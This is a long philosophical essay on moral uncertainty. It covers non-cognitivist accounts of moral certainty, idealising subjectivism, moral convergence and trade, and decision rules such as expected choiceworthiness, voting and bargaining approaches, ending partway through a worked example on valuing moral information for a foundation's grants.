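The philosopher James Lenman proposes that wondering whether something is wrong means wondering whether a cleverer, better-informed version of oneself would disapprove of it. This is a question of fact, so a person can have an ordinary degree of belief about the answer. But she may also doubt whether her improved self's approval is a good guide to what is right, and Lenman's account cannot represent that doubt. Michael Ridge tried to include it by adding the strength of her desire to do what an idealized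 adviser would approve of, compared with her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues point out that falling in love would then make her less certain about morality, because it would strengthen her other desires. If Ridge used the absolute strength of the desire instead, depression could eliminate her moral certainty by weakening that desire. Ridge no longer holds this view and calls the objections to it powerful.

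Andrew Sepielli separates certainty from importance more neatly, treating certainty as how strongly a person favours blaming an act and importance as how strong that blame would be. Someone who is very sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong strongly favours blaming it weakly, while someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong weakly favours blaming it strongly. However, a utilitarian might be certain that murder is wrong and still oppose blaming murderers, because he thinks blame does more harm than good. Sepielli also needs a maximum for his scale of certainty, and he sets it at how much a person favours "blaming or not blaming". Anyone less than certain that breaking promises is wrong must then prefer blaming-or-not-blaming to blaming, and it is hard to understand what that preference could be. Bykvist and Olson (2017) reject two further proposals in *Non-Cognitivism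 and Fundamental Moral Certitude*.

The best reply is probably to stop looking for a special attitude. Ridge later proposed that non-cognitivists can say exactly what their opponents say about certainty, a proposal that *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* examines. Quasi-realists start from desire-like attitudes and try to justify talk of moral beliefs and moral truth. If they succeed, the same account of what it is to be 70 per cent sure that it will rain can also cover being 70 per cent sure that factory farming is wrong. The reply therefore depends on their explanation of how an attitude can count as a belief. But their opponents also face a difficulty, because one common way to define a degree of belief is by the bets a person would accept, and nobody knows how to settle a bet on whether utilitarianism is true.

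A non-cognitivist could also replace the idea of moral uncertainty with ambivalence. A person torn between two attitudes can still weigh them, although the weights would no longer be chances of being right. MacAskill and colleagues do not claim to have proved that every non-cognitivist account fails. Even a person who can't say what it means to be 70 per cent confident in a moral view may want to know whether she would keep her attitudes after considering arguments against them.

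### What a person would value after reflection

Idealising subjectivists make something like Lenman's improved self the source of value. On their view, something is valuable relative to a person because she would value it if she went through some idealising process, such as acquiring all the relevant information, imagining it vividly and removing inconsistencies. Her idealised self's attitudes create this value rather than detect a value that was already there. The view appeals to people who find non-natural facts hard to believe in but still want to say that someone can be wrong about what matters.

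Carlsmith, who has treated this view as something like his best guess, gives examples of mistakes it can explain. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer, and wishes she didn't. Only Alfred is wrong about a fact. Denny already knows what the money could do, and Harriet has two conflicting desires. Anyone who says that Denny's more sympathetic mood reveals what he values, or that Harriet's kinder wish should win, is siding with one part of the person against another, and no further information will settle which part to side with.

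Different ways of idealising the same person can produce different values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether her idealised self has read it. She might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say it had helped her see the truth. The order of her experiences could also matter, as it does in ordinary life, where a man may take up Stoicism because of whom he happened to fall in love with.

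If she chooses the procedure herself, she may be undecided between several, or choose one that fixes her beliefs before she has learned very much. Asking which procedure she would choose once idealised is circular, and it also rules out very few procedures. If a captor brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she might well judge afterwards that the brainwashing was an ideal procedure.

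Even if a procedure had only one possible outcome, she could still ask why she should accept it. Carlsmith's idealised self might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold full information. It might want to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can't understand, while he feels drawn to a world of happy puppies. This self may have seen something precious, or it may just have become alien to him. A realist would say there is a fact about which world is better, even if nobody can discover it, but a subjectivist can't say this because the idealised self's attitudes were supposed to settle the question.

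Carlsmith still sees a role for reflection. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so doing either would be a mistake for him, even if those versions disagreed about much else. He suggests treating them as advisers who deserve different degrees of trust, and accepting that at some point he has to decide what to value rather than discover it.

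Gloor comes to a similar conclusion and proposes replacing the phrase "moral uncertainty" with more specific ones. A person may be *deferring to moral reflection*, treating her present views as provisional because she expects a wiser self to improve on them. She may have *under-defined values*, in which case nothing about her, including what she would think after reflecting, settles what she values. Or she may have *metaethical uncertainty*, and perhaps act as though realism were true because she thinks her choices matter more if it is. These call for different responses. Someone who is right to defer has something to find out, but someone whose values are under-defined could reflect for years and still face a choice she might as well have made at the start.

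To show how many choices remain, Gloor describes a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser and simulations in which a visitor can try out other lives. The visitor would have to decide whether to bring friends whose values might influence hers, what order to hear the arguments in, and whether to trust a version of herself with new emotions. Poverty and disease might seem less urgent to her while the outside world was paused. She could also go badly wrong, for instance by trying a sweet so delicious that she came to regard eating it as the highest good.

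Gloor therefore thinks no single degree of deference is right for everyone. People who suspect they haven't grasped the alternatives should stay open-minded, while people who understand them well may reasonably keep their convictions. One reader objected that no conviction is safe while a better argument might still turn up. Gloor answered that having a conviction means being very confident that one won't change one's mind, not making it impossible to do so. This answer is sensible, but Marcus Aurelius could have said the same about his own convictions.

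### When a change of values is a loss

In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who wants to buy her partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, she could no longer justify favouring her partner over strangers and would spend the money differently. Few people would see this as a reason not to buy the present. If there is a moral fact about partiality, buying the present may mean refusing a correction. If there isn't, her reflective self need not have noticed anything she has missed, and she may only have described a way she could stop caring about her partner.

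This seems to be the best argument against reflection, and Gloor accepts part of it. He compares moral ideals to athletic fitness. A marathon runner knows that a sprinter is fit in a different way and that neither kind of fitness is the correct one, but this gives her no reason to stop training for marathons. If something she read made her lose interest in distance running, that would be a loss by her present standards, even if she came to enjoy sprinting.

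In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a more general conservatism, a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. Cohen adds that people should accept some things as given. He writes about valuable things in general, but the idea extends naturally to moral outlooks. A religious way of life or a tradition of hospitality can be precious to the people who live by it, and a more defensible outlook might not make up for its loss.

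In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) doubts that this bias can consist in extra value that things have because they exist. Suppose a society's outlook is worth 10 and gets a bonus of 3 for existing. Its members should not exchange it for an outlook worth 12, but they should exchange it for one worth 14. If they mistakenly adopt the one worth 12, that outlook gets the bonus and is now worth 15, so they should keep it, although they should have adopted the one worth 14 in the first place. What they should value therefore depends on an accident. Bader also asks why the bonus that a replacement would get once it existed shouldn't count in its favour from the start. If it did, the bias would make no difference. He thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status that people must respect. That avoids the arithmetic but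 leaves unclear how much better an alternative has to be before people may adopt it.

Other philosophers explain the appeal of Cohen's examples without assuming a general bias towards what exists. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can account for many of them by counting historical significance as a source of value. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) traces the reason to conserve to certain properties that only some valuable things have. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a psychological explanation, that people become attached to the things in their lives, including things of no great value, and breaking the attachment hurts. If Quigley is right, the reason to conserve present values gets weaker over long periods, because people who don't yet exist are not attached to anything. That reason would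 more easily justify changing values slowly than never changing them.

Cohen's bias also protects only what is valuable, and even then not absolutely. A slaveholder could not have invoked it without first showing that slavery had some value worth keeping. Values also change through wars, migration and advertising, whether or not anyone reflects. Someone afraid of losing her values therefore has reason to examine them and decide which ones she wants to keep. If she instead made them all permanent, she would also preserve any mistakes she would have wanted to correct.

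### Whether people who reflect would agree

A donor who wants the distant future to go well depends on other people's values as well as her own, since other people will be running most of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that reflection probably won't lead everyone to the same values, or at least won't bring their values close enough together.

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. But these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may end once people have enough of them. A hedonist and someone who thinks that wellbeing consists in satisfied preferences would both start by curing diseases. With more advanced technology, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Some present agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president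 announced a revelation at a time of intense federal pressure.

Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. Two people who start in the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they went. If they walk a hundred miles, even a small difference in direction can leave them far apart. People may agree now only because nobody has reflected very far yet.

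In a simple version of the model, two walkers take equal steps in random directions, and the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps. After a hundred steps each, they are about 14 steps apart, and after a million, about 1,400. Now suppose that before each random step, both walkers move 1 per cent of the way towards the same landmark. However long they walk, they will typically be no more than about ten steps apart. So randomness does not by itself prevent agreement, but lasting agreement needs a cause, such as a moral truth that good arguments tend to reveal, or some part of human nature that keeps pulling people back towards similar views.

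If there is a moral truth, people have a better chance of coming to believe it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would act on it. They expect it to strike most people as weird or even alien, since it may not resemble what people already want. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people to act. If such beliefs do, people may prefer not to learn truths that would demand a great deal of them, much as some avoid lectures about charity. Otherwise, people may learn the truth and still act as they did before.

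The problem is partly that people can want to do good in two senses. Suppose Alice pays for bed nets because she wants to protect children from malaria. If she would keep doing so after learning that something else was better, she is motivated to do good only *de re*, meaning that she wants a particular thing she happens to think good. If she would switch, she is motivated to do good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Alice's attachment to the actual children is attractive, and a person who cared about them only because morality required it would be slightly chilling. But moral discoveries will not redirect people who have no *de dicto* motivation, and Moorhouse and MacAskill see little sign that most people have much of it.

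They doubt that better advice or greater wealth would supply it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people with superintelligent AI advisers could do the same. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income.

If there is no moral truth, reflection may not lead people to the same moral beliefs. Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. People with more complicated views would also have to agree on how to trade one good against another. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open questions "free parameters". The process of reflection has its own free parameters, such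 as how to weigh intuition against simplicity. They think shared human preferences are far too weak to make people choose the same answers, and compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

The narrowness of the moral target matters only if a near miss is nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely here on their earlier argument that a future with one serious flaw can lose most of its possible value. If most of the value survives small disagreements, human nature might bring people close enough to the target.

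### Trading with people who still disagree

Their answer to lasting disagreement is moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something that matters less to them. Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think this makes the world better. On a much larger scale, people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians filled the other reachable galaxies with as much wellbeing as possible. Each group would get almost everything it wanted. Such a trade could work even if only a small minority found the right view and wanted to act on it.

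Trade works less well when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two believers who want to devote the universe to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If the correct view values each additional galaxy as much as the last, its supporters will have to bargain with everyone else who wants as many galaxies as possible, including people who want them as collector's items. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess very roughly that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people with such unlimited wants.

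Threats are a more serious weakness. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. He is worse off whether or not he gives in. Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage if harms are easier to produce than benefits, or matter more. For example, if people used 2 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit did 49 times as much harm as a unit spent elsewhere did good, the harm would cancel out all the good (0.98 − 0.02 × 49 = 0). Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into threats in depth, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because spreading the idea could make threats more likely. Trade could also fail if a few people held all the power, or if a majority banned what a minority valued most.

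Some of these arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's value from under 1 per cent of the best achievable to nearly 10 per cent. After closer analysis, he lowered it slightly, to his present 5 to 10 per cent. This is a considered judgement, not the result of a calculation. Someone less worried about threats, or less convinced that the target is narrow, could reasonably give a much higher figure.

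### What remains of the case for reflection

Some moral judgements rest on factual errors, and others conflict with what the same people believe or want. Realists, relativists and non-cognitivists can all agree that a man who supported genocide because he believed in a Jewish conspiracy was making a mistake. Looking for errors like his is worthwhile on all three views, so someone with no settled opinion about metaethics could sensibly start there.

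A relativist has little reason to go further, unless she accepts the norms her culture would endorse on reflection. A non-cognitivist can also work out which of her conflicting attitudes she is willing to live with. If the quasi-realist reply succeeds, she can say everything a realist says about the fallibility of whole societies, and can keep the premise that present values contain serious errors.

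Reflection can show an idealising subjectivist what she would value, but only until reasonable ways of continuing to reflect lead to different answers. After that she has to choose between them, and paying for more reflection won't settle the choice. Her results may not hold for anyone else, so a foundation that takes this view can't assume that the people it helps would have reached the same conclusions.

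Moral realists have the clearest reason to think that everyone might be wrong, but much less reason to be confident that reflection would find the truth or that anyone would act on it. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about motivation, a realist who funds moral inquiry should also fund efforts to make people willing to act on its conclusions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that someone who is unsure whether reflective people would converge should act mainly on the assumption that they would, rather than seek power so that at least her own values prevail. They give some illustrative numbers. Suppose first that nobody would converge, that she holds a billionth of the world's power, and that the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she held all of it. Multiplying her power by a hundred would raise that fraction to a millionth. Now suppose that people,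 and perhaps aliens and AIs, would broadly converge, and that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving to achieve 10 per cent of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would add 0.00001 × 0.1, or a millionth, of the possible value, and they think that a person who devoted her life to raising it could add more than that.

Gloor would accept this kind of wager for people without firm convictions, who have little to lose by keeping an open mind. For people with firm convictions, he thinks what they would give up if there is no moral truth matters as much as what they would gain if there is one. Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison also puts the value of a future everyone would endorse on the same scale as the value of a future that suits one person, and it is not obvious what would justify that.

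## Choosing a rule for acting under moral uncertainty

Two people might each think there is a one in three chance that animals matter as much as people. The first ignores the possibility because it is probably false, while the second eats less meat because of it. If new arguments raised the chance to 45 per cent, only the second would have a reason to change what she does. The value of reflection to a person therefore depends on the rule she uses to choose actions when she is uncertain about morality.

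Suppose a minister must decide how to feed a poor country. She is 51 per cent confident that only people matter morally and 49 per cent confident that chickens matter too. Expanding chicken farming would produce the most food. Banning it would spare the most chickens but leave many people hungry. Subsidising lentils would feed people almost as well and put most chicken farms out of business. The table shows each option's choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the moral reasons for it if a given view is true. The numbers come from an abstract case in Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*.

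| Option | Only people matter (51%) | Chickens matter too (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expand chicken farming | 10 | −10 |
| Subsidise lentils | 9 | 9 |
| Ban chicken farming | −10 | 10 |

Most people would probably tell her to subsidise lentils, because she would then be sure of doing nearly the best thing, but not every rule supports that advice.

### Acting on the most probable theory

Under My Favourite Theory, the minister acts on the view she finds most probable, so she expands chicken farming. Gustafsson observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that many people do something like this when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. The rule is simple and does not require comparing how much is at stake on different theories. But by following it, the minister accepts a 49 per cent chance of doing something terrible because she finds the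 view that favours expansion slightly more probable.

Her choice can also depend on how finely she divides up her views. Lloyd imagines someone who has a credence of 0.01 in each of 98 theories on which an option is the best available, and 0.02 in one theory on which it is the worst. If she follows her favourite theory, she should reject the option even though she is 98 per cent sure that it is best. She could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be right. Gustafsson objects that her preferences can then run in a circle, and someone could exploit this to lead her through a series of exchanges that leaves her worse off.

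A defender of My Favourite Theory can answer the complaint about stakes by denying that stakes can be compared across moral views. The view that only people matter doesn't determine how ten points on that view compare with ten points on the other. Gustafsson defended the rule in earlier work with Olle Torpman but now rejects it because of an argument that doesn't depend on such comparisons.

Suppose someone is evenly divided between two theories. She knows that a new paper contains a good argument for one of them, but not which one, and that reading it will raise her confidence in that theory to 60 per cent. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. If she follows My Favourite Theory, she will take the risky option whichever theory the paper supports. If the first theory is true, there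 is a 60 per cent chance that the paper supports it, so the expected value of her policy on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. The calculation is the same for the second theory. She can therefore see before reading the paper that her policy has a lower expected value than the safe option's 4, whichever theory is true.

Her options depend on which argument turns out to be good, which is a little strange. In a longer version of the case, Gustafsson has chance determine her options instead, and the rule still does worse, 5.3 to 6.

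She could avoid the loss by deciding to play safe before she reads the paper, and then sticking to her plan. Gustafsson replies that a conscientious person would not disregard new moral evidence because of an earlier plan. This objection seems right, and it is especially serious for anyone considering paying for moral evidence.

### Weighing every theory

To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the minister multiplies each number in the table by her credence in the corresponding view and adds up the results for each option. Lentils score 9, expanding chicken farming scores 0.2 (0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10), and banning it scores −0.2. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as their default rule, partly because people already handle factual uncertainty in much the same way. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) compares the rule to wearing a seat belt,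 which makes sense even for a driver who does not expect to crash.

Lloyd doubts the parallel. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect her luck to even out, so she will almost certainly do best by maximising expected value. But if chickens matter, they matter every time the minister makes a decision about them, so her moral errors will not cancel out. This removes one argument for the rule but not all of them, because people also have good reason to insure against risks they will face only once.

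A harder problem is finding an exchange rate between theories. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks populations by their average happiness, while total utilitarianism ranks them by their total happiness. Suppose one unit counts equally on both theories, and the world's population could grow from 6 billion to 24 billion if average happiness fell by half. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion times the original average, while average happiness would fall by only half the original average. The stakes would therefore be 12 billion times higher on the total view, and the average view would hardly ever affect a decision. Lloyd adds that if average happiness counted at a much higher rate, the average view would outweigh the total view in other cases, such as when adding a billion people lowered the average by 0.1 per cent.

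MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count seem to agree on how much it matters to save a human life, which would give a common unit for comparing their theories. Lloyd answers that only the utilitarian who thinks animals don't count believes it is always wrong to treat a person badly in order to benefit animals, so one could just as well say that human life matters more on her theory. That description is strained, because both would do exactly the same for a drowning child. Still, the example shows at most that some theories are comparable.

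MacAskill and colleagues also suggest that different theories could measure choiceworthiness on one universal scale. Gustafsson objects that there would then be a version of utilitarianism on which everything matters twice as much as on another, and none of the standard arguments for utilitarianism favours either version. A person would have to divide her credence between them arbitrarily, instead of choosing an arbitrary exchange rate between theories. He still thinks maximising expected value may be the best approach available, because a person who keeps the same exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, will never follow a plan that is worse than some alternative on every theory she takes seriously.

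Makins proposes to set the exchange rate by asking the person how much she would want each option, supposing a given theory were true. This method can include views like the Ten Commandments, which assign no numbers. However, if the minister would care little about chickens even supposing they mattered, she could give them little weight, which many people would call a moral failing.

### When an improbable theory decides everything

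If a rule takes stakes into account, a very unlikely theory can decide the choice because its stakes are enormous. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone who is 99.999 per cent confident in a moderate theory, on which option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 5. She gives her remaining 0.001 per cent credence to a theory on which A is worth 5 and B is worth a million. B then has the higher expected value, about 15 compared with 10 for A, even though she is almost sure that B is worse.

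MacAskill and colleagues reply that tiny chances of huge gains cause the same problem when we are uncertain about facts, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. Baker examines several candidate solutions and finds faults in each. One is to cap how much anything can count. With a cap of 100, the million shrinks to 100 and the moderate theory wins. But stakes of 100,000 and 10,000 also shrink to 100, so someone with a credence of 0.49 in a theory with the larger stakes and 0.51 in one with the smaller stakes would have to follow the second theory. She should also be unsure whether to use a cap at all, and if she weighs that question by its stakes, the uncapped rule could win.

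Another possible rule is to disregard theories that one knows to be false. A person may well know that a stranger who promises miracles in exchange for her wallet is lying, but it is much less plausible that she knows there are no absolute moral prohibitions.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the highest degree on their definition. They propose using a weighted median instead, or an average that leaves out extreme values. In their example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. The left room has a 50 per cent chance of containing four people, and the right room certainly contains one. On a utilitarian theory with 99 per cent of the credence, going left scores −1 and going right −2. On a theory of strict duties with the other 1 per cent, they score −10,000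 and −1,000. The weighted averages are about −101 for left and −12 for right, so the robot goes right because of the improbable theory. The weighted medians are −1 and −2, so under that rule it goes left. But when there are only two theories, the weighted median is the value on the more probable one, so the minister would expand chicken farming, as under My Favourite Theory.

### Giving theories a vote

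MacAskill and colleagues use different rules for different cases. For theories that only rank options, they propose a Borda count. An option's score on a theory is the number of options that are worse minus the number that are better. The minister weights each score by her credence in that theory and adds the results. Expanding chicken farming scores 0.51 × 2 − 0.49 × 2, or 0.04, while lentils score 0 and the ban scores −0.04. Under this rule she should expand chicken farming, because a ranking does not show how close lentils come to first place. Suppose she could also subsidise beans, which are slightly worse than lentils on both views. Lentils then score 1 and chicken farming only 0.06, so adding an option she has no reason to choose changes her decision.

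For theories that measure differences but have no common unit, they propose variance voting. The minister rescales each theory so that the options' values have the same variance under every theory, then chooses the option with the highest weighted sum. Both views in the table already have the same variance, so the minister chooses lentils without rescaling.

The aim is to give equally probable theories an equal say. Baker thinks this is sometimes exactly wrong. Suppose someone is torn between Peter Singer's view that affluent people must give a great deal to the poor and Dudeism, a religion that is modelled on a film character and mainly teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, she should devote far more of her time and money to the poor than to bowling, but an equal say would give the two equal weight. A defender could reasonably reply that equal treatment is the least arbitrary choice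 when nobody can compare the stakes, but most people would be confident that more is at stake on Singer's view.

Gustafsson's case of the new paper also counts against both voting methods when they are applied only to the options currently available. With two options, each method amounts to following the more probable theory.

### Dividing resources and making deals

Nick Bostrom and others proposed that a person who is uncertain about morality imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates debate and bargain over what she should do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) examine this idea in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

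Lloyd replaces the parliament with a market. He imagines a banker who has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours donating to global health and 0.4 in one that favours benefiting future generations. On each theory, a dollar given to the right cause does five times as much good as a dollar given to the other. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would mean giving everything to global health, but Lloyd thinks she should split the money 60–40. Under his property rights theory, an imaginary representative of each theory owns a share of her money that matches her credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares or trade with each other. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a similar approach and note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently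 in this way.

Trade matters because a proportional split can be wasteful. In one of their examples, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which it is wrong to create anyone. If she gave half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects would cancel out. The representatives of both theories would rather she gave everything to bed nets, so she should do that. The minister's representatives would agree on lentils, which are worth 9 to both. If they failed to agree, each would have a chance of deciding alone equal to the minister's credence in its theory. That lottery would be worth 0.2 to one representative and −0.2 to the other.

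To choose between possible deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed. They multiply together each representative's gain over having no deal, and pick the deal with the largest product. If all of one theory's numbers were ten times as large, every product would be too, and the best deal would stay the same. So the representatives need no exchange rate, and having enormous stakes gives a theory no extra influence. By the same reasoning, Lloyd's approach gives a theory no more weight if everything becomes a hundred times more serious according to that theory. He accepts this because he denies that such comparisons between theories make sense.

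Some choices leave nothing to divide or trade. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider letting her draw lots, with a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of them finds this plausible, but another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also consider having her take the option most likely to win the draw, which is to leave the man alone.

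Neither version solves the problem in Gustafsson's new-paper example if the representatives start bargaining after the reader has read the paper. The representative of the theory that the paper supports could expect 4.6 from a draw and only 4 from the safe option, so there would be no deal. The reader would again do worse on both theories than if she had always chosen the safe option. Bargaining before she read the paper could produce a deal to choose the safe option, but she would have to keep to that deal after reading it, and Gustafsson rejects plans of that kind.

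Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the related worry that the outcome depends on which decisions the representatives negotiate together. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that they should negotiate over all the plans the person can decide on now. This limit is sensible, though how far ahead someone can decide is rather vague.

### What the rules imply about moral inquiry

Suppose an infallible oracle could tell the minister whether chickens matter. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she can expect 9 points without the oracle and 10 with it, so the answer is worth one point to her. If she could not compromise by subsidising lentils, she could expect at most 0.2 points without the oracle, and the answer would be worth 9.8. Moral knowledge is therefore worth less to her when a good compromise is available.

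Lloyd works through a similar case in which the decision-maker is evenly divided and has 100 units to spend, and finds that the oracle is worth up to $100. His own theory gives the same figure because each representative is certain that her theory is true, so she expects the oracle to confirm it and give her control of the whole budget. Both therefore want to pay, although at most one of them can be right.

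Under My Favourite Theory, the minister has no reason to pay anything. She assesses the offer on the view that only people matter, and if that view is true, the oracle will only tell her to do what she already planned to do. She might learn that she was wrong, but under this rule she can't take that possibility into account beforehand. With a Borda count, consulting the oracle is one more option to rank. If the fee is small, this option ranks second on both views and wins, but its score would be the same however important the discovery was. With variance voting, the size of the gain matters, but only relative to the other options on the same view.

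Baker points out that anyone who accepted fanaticism would also have to make research into high-stakes theories a top priority, and would end up leaving philosophy for comparative religion and mysticism.

All these estimates of the oracle's worth assume that we use each theory only to assess what happens if that theory is true. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, shows how much the estimates depend on this assumption. In his example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her, or give it up for a coin toss that might win her a mug worth 96. On the standard theory of rational choice, the toss is worth 48. On a more cautious theory, a 50 per cent chance counts as only 25 per cent, so the toss is worth 24. Rita thinks the two theories equally likely, and an oracle could tell her which is correct.

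If Rita plans to follow the oracle's answer, she has a 25 per cent chance of winning the mug, a 50 per cent chance of keeping the sticker and a 25 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. This plan is worth 40 on the standard theory and 22 on the cautious one. Gambling without asking is better on both theories, so she should not ask the oracle, even for free, if she uses My Favourite Theory, expected choiceworthiness or the usual voting rules in this way.

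Under a repair that Russell considers, the plan is worth 48 if the standard theory is true, because she would gamble, and 32 if the cautious theory is true, because she would keep the sticker. The average is 40, compared with 36 for gambling, so asking is worthwhile. But Russell also finds that always wanting answers to normative questions is inconsistent with always wanting answers to factual ones. Moral information can still be valuable in particular cases, but given this inconsistency, an agent should not assume that her rule will favour inquiry just because the truth would be useful.

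### Whether moral doubt should affect action

The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson are externalists and reject all these rules. On their view, if chickens do not matter, the minister should expand chicken farming regardless of her doubts.

Harman worries that if people ought to act on their moral credences, a slaveholder who was certain that slavery was right did what he ought to have done, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame him. A defender of moral hedging can reply that MacAskill and colleagues ask what a rational and morally conscientious person with given beliefs would choose, and that someone who makes that choice may still be to blame. They also leave open whether the relevant credences are those a person has or those she ought to have, and a slaveholder who had heard the arguments against slavery ought not to have been certain.

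Weatherson objects to the motive behind hedging. He draws on Michael Smith's claim that good people care directly about things like honesty and the welfare of their friends, and that caring about these things only because they are right is a fetish. If the minister closes chicken farms only because they might be wrong, she seems more concerned with her own moral record than with chickens.

But a person can love her friends and also want not to wrong anyone. If she had grown up feeling nothing for enslaved people, this *de dicto* motivation might have been the only thing that made her listen to the arguments against slavery. The minister may not need to think about rightness at all. She may worry about the chickens while being unsure how much their suffering counts, much as a firefighter may worry about people who might be in a burning building. Weatherson could answer that the firefighter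 is unsure of a fact, while the minister knows all the facts about chickens and is unsure only whether to care. The disagreement is then about whether moral ignorance is more like ignorance of facts or a lack of concern.

Even if Harman and Weatherson are right, the minister may have a reason to inquire. If chickens matter, she ought to protect them, and she is more likely to do so if she finds out that they matter. This reason depends on whether chickens matter and not on her doubts, so it applies just as much to a minister who feels certain that they don't. A minister whose present view is correct may have no such reason, and may even do better to avoid arguments that would mislead her. Neither minister can tell which position she is in, so Harman and Weatherson's view gives them little help in deciding how much to spend on inquiry. The ministers could still look for evidence about whether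 people who study moral questions tend to give up false views more often than true ones. That is partly a factual question, and Harman and Weatherson can agree that people should act on their evidence about facts.

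## Calculating what moral information is worth

A minister who weighs every theory would gain one point from an oracle that could tell her whether chickens matter. She still wouldn't know how much public money to offer for the answer. MacAskill and colleagues propose a way to work this out, borrowed from the standard method for valuing factual information.

The first example is Jonny, an ice-cream seller who can hire a beach stall for $10. If the day is sunny, he will sell fifty cones at a profit of a dollar each, before paying for the stall. If it rains, he will sell none. He thinks sun and rain are equally likely, so hiring the stall is worth 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10, or $15. With a perfect forecast, he would hire the stall only on a sunny day, which is worth 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $0, or $20. He should therefore pay up to $5 for the forecast.

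For moral information, choiceworthiness takes the place of money. The information is worth the expected choiceworthiness of the best decision a person can make with it, minus that of the best decision she can make without it. In symbols:

*V* = Σ P(*j*) × max EC(*A* | *j*) − max EC(*A*)

Here *j* is an answer she might get, P(*j*) is its probability, and EC(*A* | *j*) is the expected choiceworthiness of option *A* once she has that answer. "Max" means she takes the best option available, and Σ means she adds up the results for all possible answers.

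If the same option is best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing. Jonny would gain nothing from the forecast if he could sell forty cones in the rain, because he would hire the stall anyway. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, describes someone who learns that a pessimistic theory about risk is true, which makes all her options look worse but may not change which one is best. The formula leaves out benefits such as peace of mind.

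MacAskill and colleagues assume a perfectly rational person who always does what she judges best. Few institutions are like that, so a foundation, like the donor considering a year of study, should also multiply the value of the information by the chance that its board would act on the findings.

### Bed nets or hens

Suppose the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Malaria nets provide one extra year of healthy life (a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY) for every $100, so $10 million would provide 100,000 QALYs. She could instead fund campaigns that persuade egg producers to give up cages. She believes that every $100 would allow 3,800 hens to live outside a cage for their year or so of life. She is 99 per cent sure that this has no value, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is worth a hundredth of a QALY per hen. If it is, the campaigns would be worth 38 QALYs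 per $100, or 3.8 million in all.

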